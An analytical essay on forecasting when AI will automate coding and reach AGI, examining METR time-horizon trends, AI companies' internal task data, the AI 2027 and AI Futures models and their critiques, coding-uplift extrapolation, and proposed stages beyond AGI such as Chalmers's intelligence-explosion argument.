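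Those results can't be turned into a useful doubling time. Going from 50% to 65% raises the log-odds of success by 0.62. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6, as in the earlier example of METR's formula, the horizon becomes about twice as long, or one doubling in those 15 months. If each doubling of task length lowers them by only 0.1, the horizon becomes about 73 times as long, or one doubling about every two and a half months. When the slope is nearly flat, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the trend.

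The result also complicates the usual criticism that METR's tasks overstate AI's abilities. Models in mid-2024 had a 50% success rate on these three-hour tasks, but horizons of only minutes on METR's suite. The standards differ, since the workers judged whether text was good enough to use, while METR's programs check whether code works. But forecasters can't assume that horizons are always shorter for ordinary office work than for software.

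Where the link is weak, it is better to fix the task length and track the success rate. This brings back the 100% ceiling, but it avoids treating a modest improvement as a seventyfold one.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's original tasks were all "easily verified", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. This could affect how fast AI improves as well as how well it performs, since Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. AI's performance on work that depends on judgement could fall further behind even as the METR chart keeps rising.

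Kinniment and colleagues' report of 20 November 2026 included two tasks of this kind, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations (tests of what AIs can do), and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rates the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America, which quotes both ratings, also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If both accounts are right, a design can clear METR's bar without being worth using.

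In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI researchers need a similar skill, because they constantly have to decide whether an argument for an experiment is any good before they can see the results.

The evaluation-design result is modest evidence that AI is improving at judgement as well, but it doesn't show how fast. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are ranks with no known distance between them, so the next step up could take three months or three years. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, forecasters have to put a wide range on when AI will acquire research judgement, even if their range for the software trend is narrow.

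### What OpenAI and Google found in their own work

Real work at AI companies is a better test for forecasts of automated research, because it is the work that the AIs would have to take over. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compared how often its agents completed research tasks without human help in March and October. The tasks came from the company's own research, and OpenAI grouped them by how long it estimated they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups:

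| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months. That is fast progress on real work, but the rates were still low for models whose benchmark horizons, on most estimates, had passed a full working day months earlier.

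The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which means checking that a model is learning properly and nothing has broken. They succeeded 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that people are "still central to AI development".

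Suppose again that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. The gap between 79% and 25% is then equivalent to four doublings, or making a task 16 times longer. The two kinds of work may differ in typical length, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, a single horizon for AI research would average over jobs that agents could nearly take over and jobs at which they usually fail.

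Applying METR's formula to the table also gives rough horizons. The calculation below assumes that every task in a group has the group's middle length on a doubling scale, which is about 2.8 hours for the first group and 5.7 hours for the second. The slope can differ between March and October in the first two rows, but is the same for both months in the last two.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
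|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, one slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80%, one slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

At 50% success, the horizon grew quickly under both assumptions. At 80%, it either quadrupled or barely changed, depending on the assumption, and four numbers are too few to show which is right. The 80% figures are also much less reliable because they lie far below the shortest task in either group. Nguyen and Fithian offer some reason to prefer the single slope, which predicted results on METR's data better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. But METR gives every AI the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers gave their agents whatever needed doing that month.

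That difference could bias the trend in either direction. If researchers handed over harder work as their agents improved, the October tasks were harder than March tasks of the same length, and the figures understate progress. The figures overstate progress if researchers learned which jobs the agents fail at and stopped assigning them. The human times are also estimates, and a task presumably counts as failed even if the agent needed only one small hint.

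Google has begun to publish comparable figures in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing how the company built and tested the model. From that card, Naam derives an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on Google's internal work, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI. The similar results from two companies with different models and staff make it less likely that OpenAI's figure is low only because of how the company counts.

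Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. This finding doesn't follow directly from a short horizon, because an agent that fails most long tasks could still speed up research by saving time on short ones.

### Naam's comparison

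Naam compared these internal figures with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. For each company, he converted the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR-style 80% horizon. The converted horizon was 33 times the one implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times the one implied by Google's. Against the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

He made a second comparison using the best model from any company. By his reconstruction, the leading 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. He concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing.

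Naam records three replies. The first, that the ECI may be the wrong measure, has considerable merit. Nobody measured the 26.7-hour horizon directly, and METR considers even its 50% horizons unreliable above 16 hours. METR's own results also suggest a lower number. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a little over four hours by September. To reach 26.7 hours by then, it would have had to double about every six weeks.

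If 26.7 hours is replaced with four hours, the ratio for OpenAI falls from 133 to about 20, which is still a big gap. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, which would shrink the gap much further. If Moss is right, most of the gap comes from a fault in the benchmark figure and would appear even if real work were no harder than METR's tasks. The gap would still be a problem for anyone who had relied on that figure.

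The second reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain why the ratio is 133 when the comparison uses the best model from any company but only 33 when it uses OpenAI's own. It can't explain the ratio of 33, because both sides of that comparison concern OpenAI's model. Anthropic's lead, if it has one, might therefore account for a factor of four, or two doublings.

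It is hard to check whether Anthropic's agents do better on real work. Naam complains that the company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR's heavily redacted assessment doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help its competitors. That may be a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the unpublished evidence.

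The third reply is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug in a system it can't access, or to implement an idea that can't work. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them, but they are common in a company's daily work.

A small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible at every length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent then needs to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which raises the required log-odds from 1.39 to 2.77. With a slope of 0.6, this makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter, even though the agent is no worse at the possible tasks. The 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. If 20% or more of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon drops to zero. A few broken tasks would have the same effect on METR's 99% horizon.

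This reply seems the strongest of the three, at least as an objection to using 80%. It also fits a detail of OpenAI's data. If about 38% of the tasks were impossible in both months, the slopes for March and October would be the same, and the horizon on the possible tasks would have doubled about every three and a half months. Four data points are far too few to establish this, and 38% seems high. A company could estimate the share of impossible tasks by having experienced people attempt a random sample of the failed ones. If they also fail a task, AI's failure on it is little evidence about whether AI can replace them.

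Another possible cause is that METR and OpenAI define "human time" differently. METR times people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code. On issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The same job could therefore count as a ten-hour task for METR and a one-hour task for OpenAI, and an agent that could only just complete it would have a horizon ten times as long on METR's scale.

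None of these explanations is certain, and multiplied together they would account for far more than a 33-fold gap. But they make it hard to treat 33 as a measure of how much messier real work is than a benchmark. Still, an 80% benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean a company can expect agents to finish four out of five real tasks of that length, since OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half.

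### A constant gap and a widening gap

How much a gap matters to a forecast depends on whether it stays the same size. If benchmark horizons are always 33 times longer than horizons on real work, both have the same doubling time, and real work reaches any threshold later by

delay = d · log₂(gap)

where d is the doubling time in months. Since log₂(33) is about 5, the delay is five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. It is the same 18 months whether the threshold is a day of work or a year.

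| Size of a constant gap | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 33 times | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 41 times | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |
| 133 times | 7.1 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 177 times | 7.5 | 27 months | 52 months |

The original time-horizon study relied on this property to argue that its long-run projection would hold even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. A forecaster who accepts Naam's figure of 33 and believes it is constant should move a date of early 2028 to the middle of 2029, which is a real delay but doesn't change the general picture.

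A widening gap is different because it means that the horizon on real work has a longer doubling time. The delay then grows as the threshold gets more distant. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes in September 2026 has to double 9.7 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That takes until August 2029 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, until September 2030 at five months, and until the early 2040s at 19 months, the slowest rate in the calculation from OpenAI's data. If the gap is widening, a forecaster should extend the trend in real work rather than the benchmark's.

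So it matters a great deal whether Naam is right that the gap is growing. His evidence is the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October, and the separate-slope calculation from March to October also shows a slowdown. But the slowdown nearly disappears at 50% success, where the doubling time is between 3.5 and 5 months, and it disappears with a single slope. If a fixed share of the tasks is impossible, that could also slow the growth of the 80% horizon while agents improve at everything else. His comparison probably also overstates growth on the benchmarks, if the conversion from the ECI exaggerates the newest models' abilities.

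Earlier evidence mostly favours a constant gap. In METR's suite, performance on messy tasks improved about as fast as performance on tidy ones. Performance on computer use also improved about as fast as performance on programming, although the time horizons for computer use were much shorter. Self-driving is the clearest exception. But all three results come from 2025 or earlier. Companies have since trained their models more heavily on tasks that programs can check, and that training is the most plausible reason the gap would widen.

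A reasonable forecast for software research is therefore that the gap will most likely stay roughly constant, with a delay of one to two years, but there is a substantial chance that real work is improving more slowly. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by running its March and October agents on the same tasks, excluding impossible ones, and publishing both agents' success rates for each task length.

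## Turning an ability trend into a date for AGI

A trend line gives a time horizon for every future month, but a date for AGI also requires deciding which horizon is long enough. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland divides the AI Futures Project's original method into predicting how the horizon will grow and predicting what horizon would let AI do all of a company's coding. METR's data help with the first prediction, but nobody has data on the required horizon because no AI has reached it.

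Forecasters usually predict when a stand-in for AGI, such as the Automated Coder (AC), will arrive. They also have to allow for difficulties the measured tasks leave out, such as working in a huge codebase or without a program that checks the answer. They can raise the required time horizon, add months for each missing ability, or switch to a measure of real work that already includes those difficulties.

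### Picking a threshold

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) chose a "superhuman coder", a higher bar than an AC, as the threshold for one of the two models they published with the *AI 2027* scenario. Such a system can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies for every human research engineer with 5% of its computing power.

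Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They also required the AI to finish each task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person, which METR doesn't require. They disagreed widely about the threshold horizon. Lifland chose ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

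Lifland started with a threshold of six months, because an AI that fairly consistently finishes six-month jobs should be able to automate large coding projects. He raised it to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its testers are slower than engineers who already know the code. Jurkovic pointed out that the testers themselves have a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's method, so an AI could outperform people at a lot of coding long before its horizon reached several years.

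The calculation below shows how much this disagreement matters before any other adjustments. It counts from March 2025.

| | Threshold of 1.5 months | Threshold of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland's threshold is about 83 times Jurkovic's. That adds 29 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but only eight if it keeps shrinking.

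The full simulation added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the ones they release. It also assumed progress would speed up as AI began to help with research. Lifland and Jurkovic ran it thousands of times, drawing each input from a range, and both got a median of 2027. They disagreed about what a superhuman coder requires, but their shared assumptions about acceleration made this matter less, which is partly why they got the same year.

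### Adding time for missing abilities

Lifland gave more weight to the other model, which adds a separate delay for each missing ability. It starts from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems that METR includes in its suite. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would get in eight hours, and then how many months of progress would separate that AI from a superhuman coder. They defined each step as the previous step plus one more difficulty, so that the months could be added.

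Three sets of estimates went into the model. The third came from professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| Gap (median, in months at the 2024 pace of progress) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
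| Learning the company's own kind of work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Some of these numbers are based on evidence. To estimate the effect of working without tests, Jurkovic compared the messier and tidier tasks in METR's suite. The best success rate on messy tasks was about seven months behind the rate on tidy ones for tasks longer than an hour, and 15 months behind for shorter tasks. FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. An agent that relies so heavily on a scoring program might do much worse without one.

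The median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The calendar gap is shorter than the sums in the table suggest because, in the model, AI speeds up research along the way. After considering factors outside both models, the forecasters moved their dates to 2030, 2028 and 2033.

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this method has a poor record, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply there argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real coding, though it admits that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The last gap in the table allows for such surprises, but the estimates for it differ by a factor of five. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives an example of a requirement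 that is easy to overlook. Even on one project, a team of agents has to decide what to try first, divide the work and combine the results.

Forecasters who use both methods can easily count the same difficulty twice. When Lifland raised his threshold from six months to ten years, he was already allowing for poor feedback and unfamiliar code. The increase adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at 4.5 months per doubling. Also adding time for the gaps would make the date too late.

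### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal published a long critique of both models. Lifland and others replied in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepting several points and rejecting most of the rest.

titotal's main complaint was about the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland had given this shape a 45% probability, although METR's data did little to favour it. titotal fitted it and another accelerating curve to the same data about equally well. By 2030 the horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months long on the other.

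The forecasters agreed that they had defended the curve poorly, but decided that they should have given acceleration more weight. Besides the argument about infinite horizons, they said that long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills on one long project should also improve at them on others, so later doublings should take less progress.

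To estimate this, Lifland used his own coding experience to compare the difficulty of different doublings. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as much progress as the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92 for the group's next model, because 0.7 fitted the past badly. He sensibly made the comparisons without checking how they would affect the forecast, but its most influential number still came largely from one person's intuition.

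titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it didn't match the past. It implied that AI tools had made research *slower* a few years earlier, which none of the forecasters believed. The cause was a bug. Lifland thought AI was making algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1 back, which gives 1.87.

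In the model, half of AI progress came from algorithms and half from computing power, so overall progress at the halfway point should have been about 1.4 times as fast as in 2024, but the bug made it about twice as fast. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. The accelerating curve then matched past horizons much better, though the forecasters admitted that this was partly luck, since they hadn't checked the match before publishing.

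A third problem was that the starting horizon had strangely little effect. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

The forecasters replied that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. They think the pace of doubling depends on how capable the AI is, so a less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time. For example, a horizon of about one minute is four doublings below 15 minutes, so its first doubling should take 4.5/0.9⁴, or 6.9 months. The infinite horizon then arrives about two years later than it would from a 15-minute start. This answers the objection if the curve is right, but it also means that we can't test the curve by measuring today's horizon more accurately.

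titotal also noticed that the time-horizon chart published with *AI 2027* hadn't come from the model. The forecasters apologised and later found a separate bug in it. Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, along with a few others, moved Lifland's median in the threshold model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

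titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on models like this. The forecasters answered that the alternative is intuition alone, and that anyone deciding whether to go to law school already makes some assumption about when AGI will arrive. That is a good reason to build a model. But the median moved by more than two years mostly because of corrections to the model, so its original date deserved much less trust than the detailed simulation suggested.

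### From time horizon to effective compute to AC

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. The new model still uses METR's trend, but relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. As Lifland explained to AXRP, this lets the model account for slower growth in spending and staff, and for AI speeding up research.

The model gets from a time horizon to a date in four steps:

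1. Estimate how much additional effective compute it takes to double the time horizon, and how that amount changes with each doubling.
2. Choose the 80% horizon that an AC would need, and calculate the effective compute at which AI would reach it.
3. Simulate the growth of the leading company's effective compute, including slower growth in chips and staff and the extra research that AI makes possible.
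4. Read off when the company has enough.

Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of one hour and an AC needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to double 11 times. If effective compute grows 20-fold a year and the horizon currently doubles every four months, one doubling takes about a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. Eleven equal doublings would require about 54,000 times as much effective compute, which would take 3.7 years. If each doubling needs 8% less progress than the last, the requirement falls to about 1,700 times as much, which would take 2.5 years. If effective compute grew at half that rate from the start, those times would double to 7.3 and 5 years.

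The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median inputs, a superhuman coder arrived in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the accelerating version of the old threshold model. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to a smaller boost from AI before it can fully automate coding. The boost was smaller partly because the old model did not account for research getting harder as people use up the easy ideas. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about another. Other changes to the inputs added the last year, including about seven months from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected.

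Most of the change therefore came from correcting or adding assumptions about how research works, and only a small part from new measurements of AI.

### Which numbers move the date

In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again, this time mainly because of new data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's larger task suite showed a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

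A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes shortens the forecast. Starting from one hour, an AI needs 12.6 doublings to reach three working years. These take 69 months at 5.5 months each and 50 months at 4 months each, so the faster trend saves 19 months. Lowering the threshold to one working year removes 1.6 doublings, which at 4 months each saves only about six more months.

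The measurements also only loosely constrain the choice of threshold. Kokotajlo used his impression of a model with an 80% horizon of about an hour to revise what he thought a model with a horizon of a year or more could do. That is reasonable if the model was more useful than he had expected at that horizon, but someone less impressed could have kept the threshold at three years. In December he had asked whether a one-month horizon might be enough for an AC or whether it might need a horizon of 100 years.

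How much the choice of threshold changes the forecast date depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows how many months an 80% time horizon would take to grow from one hour to each threshold, if the first doubling takes four months.

| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling takes 8% less time | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 5% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
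| One working month | 23 | 30 | 35 |
| One working year | 30 | 44 | 57 |
| Three working years | 32 | 50 | 68 |
| Ten working years | 35 | 57 | 81 |

The whole range from one month to ten years covers only a year of calendar time if doublings get easier, but nearly four if they get harder. The table also assumes effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. In the AI Futures Model that growth slows, which is presumably one reason Kwa found that changing how much harder each doubling gets can move AC from 2028 to 2050. In December, Kokotajlo switched to a constant amount of progress per doubling, and his own inputs then gave 2034, five years later than before. Also using the recent four-month doubling time brought the date back to 2030.

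A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean less work for people. METR points out that an AI with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but each failure could be more complicated and take longer to fix. Estimating how much research would speed up requires data on the time engineers spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and coding by hand.

### Extending the speed-up of engineers

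Because of these problems, Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would rather extend the trend in coding uplift, but that nobody had measured it regularly. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made extending this trend their preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

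They assume that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Going from a 10% speed-up to a 20% speed-up is therefore one doubling, and so is going from 2x to 3x. With a doubling time of d months,

months until AC = d · log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an AC. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

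Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because engineers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, employees' answers averaged 4x. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research work, not just coding.

The doubling time came mostly from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

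Changing one or two inputs at a time shows which ones matter:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the full AI Futures Model's median, delays the forecast by less than four months. Lifland and colleagues preferred 20x for the simple version because companies can use AI on coding tasks even where it is less efficient than people. Neither figure comes from observing an AC, but the plausible range is far narrower than one month to 1,200 years. Uncertainty about today's uplift now matters much more, and companies could reduce it with better studies.

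People who enjoy using AI may overestimate how much it helps them. If employees always report twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time is still correct, but AC arrives one doubling time (five months) later than forecast. If growing enthusiasm has led them to overstate the gain more over time, the estimated trend is too steep.

Uplift has a big advantage over the time horizon because it is measured on engineers' real work. Large codebases, vague instructions and missing tests already lower it, so there is less need to add time to the forecast for them. But uplift could still stop growing if AI can't do a few of the tasks. If engineers have to do 5% of the original work by hand, their uplift can't exceed 20x even if AI does everything else instantly, and at 10% the limit is 10x. Extending a smooth curve from the early gains assumes that AI will learn the last few tasks soon enough to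 keep uplift on the curve, which the early gains can't show.

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, and were encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for AC. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and each method changes only the estimate of how much effective compute an AC needs. The model uses the same simulation each time to estimate when a company will have that much.

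The forecasters' final dates still differed by more than two years. They assumed that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

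### Checks on a forecast

A reader of such a forecast can start by varying the threshold. For a time-horizon forecast, one working month and ten working years are reasonable extremes, since serious forecasters have defended both. If the date moves by several years, the forecaster needs a good argument for the chosen threshold. If it hardly moves, the curve is probably accelerating sharply, and the forecaster needs a good argument for the acceleration instead.

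It also helps to list the abilities that the measured tasks leave out and check how the forecast accounts for each one. The date will be too early if the forecast omits an ability, and too late if it counts one twice, by both raising the threshold and adding months. For a forecast of AGI, the list has to include abilities other than coding, because all the methods here predict only when an AI coder will arrive.

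A reader can check whether the forecast date depends more on data or on assumptions by varying a measurement within its margin of error, varying a guess across its plausible range, and comparing how far the date moves. With a constant four-month doubling time, halving the estimate of today's time horizon delays the date by four months. Changing the assumption about how much harder each doubling gets can delay it by decades. Another good test is to run the model backwards. If its result for 2023 is wrong, the error should be explained before anyone relies on the model for 2028.

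## Whether to assume stages beyond AGI

Forecasters who continue past AGI can't get later dates from an ability trend, so they assume a sequence of stages. Several such sequences are in use.

### The main ladders

The oldest proposal for what follows AGI has one stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

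In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into three stages. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence rather than a sequence of stages. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, a collective one combines many lesser minds, and a quality one thinks better than any person. The three could arrive in any order or all at once.

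OpenAI's five levels, which became public in 2024, are in order: chatbots, "reasoners", "agents" that act on a user's behalf, "innovators" that help to invent things, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

The AI Futures Project's sequence starts with AC and SAR, followed by a "Superintelligent AI Researcher" (SIAR), which exceeds a company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one. ASI follows TED-AI and, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. If the median professional scored 50 on some open-ended scale and the best person 80, an ASI would score 140.

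*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a series of AI stages that includes AGI, which it places at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The highest stage is "Universal AI", a mathematical ideal that no computer can fully implement.

| Ladder | Stages | Is one called AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine | No |
| Chalmers | AI, AI+, AI++ | No, but "AI" is close to it |
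| Bostrom | Speed, collective and quality superintelligence | No |
| OpenAI | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organisations | No |
| AI Futures Project | AC, SAR, SIAR, TED-AI, ASI | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI, ASI, Universal AI | Yes |

The top stages differ even more than their names suggest, so two forecasters could give the same year for "superintelligence" and expect very different machines. For Genewein and colleagues, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. An AI that only matched human experts in every area would fall between their AGI and their ASI. The AI Futures Project compares its ASI with the best individuals, which is a much lower standard. Chalmers defines his top stage by the gap in intelligence between a person and a mouse, which nobody knows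 how to measure.

### Four claims in one assumption

A forecast that puts superintelligence some years after AGI makes four claims:

- Abilities well above human level are possible.
- AGI would lead to them.
- The stages come in a fixed order.
- The stages are distinct enough to date.

Someone can accept some of these and reject others. For example, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, but they treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need for a precise threshold between AGI and ASI.

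The claim that such abilities are possible has the most support. AI already far exceeds people in single domains such as the board game Go. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Software also has advantages over brains. A company can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, run it faster on better chips, and pool the experience of all the copies. Genewein and colleagues argue that millions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would surely amount to more than human-level intelligence.

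The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think people are close to the highest accuracy possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that AI is one of those tools, so better AI also improves what people can do.

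This is largely a disagreement about whom to compare the AI with. Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI limits the human experts to the technology of 2010, because people who could use any technology could reach ASI level at any task by first building an ASI. If the human side is fixed like this, it is hard to see why AI couldn't exceed it. If people may always use the latest AI, an AI working alone can at best match them, and only once they have nothing to add.

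### Chalmers's argument

Whether AGI would *lead* to superintelligence is a separate matter, and Chalmers gives the most careful argument that it would:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thinks the sequence is most likely to stop through lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

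Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how the first AI comes about. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is a reliable way to produce human-level intelligence, but improving the process doesn't produce geniuses. A perfect simulation of a brain wouldn't be extendible either. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer, and all of today's leading models come from machine learning.

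The third premise restates Good's argument as a chain. An AI+ is better than its creators at designing AI, so it can design a system better than itself, and each successor can do the same. For this to lead to AI++, any increase in intelligence has to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and the argument depends mainly on it.

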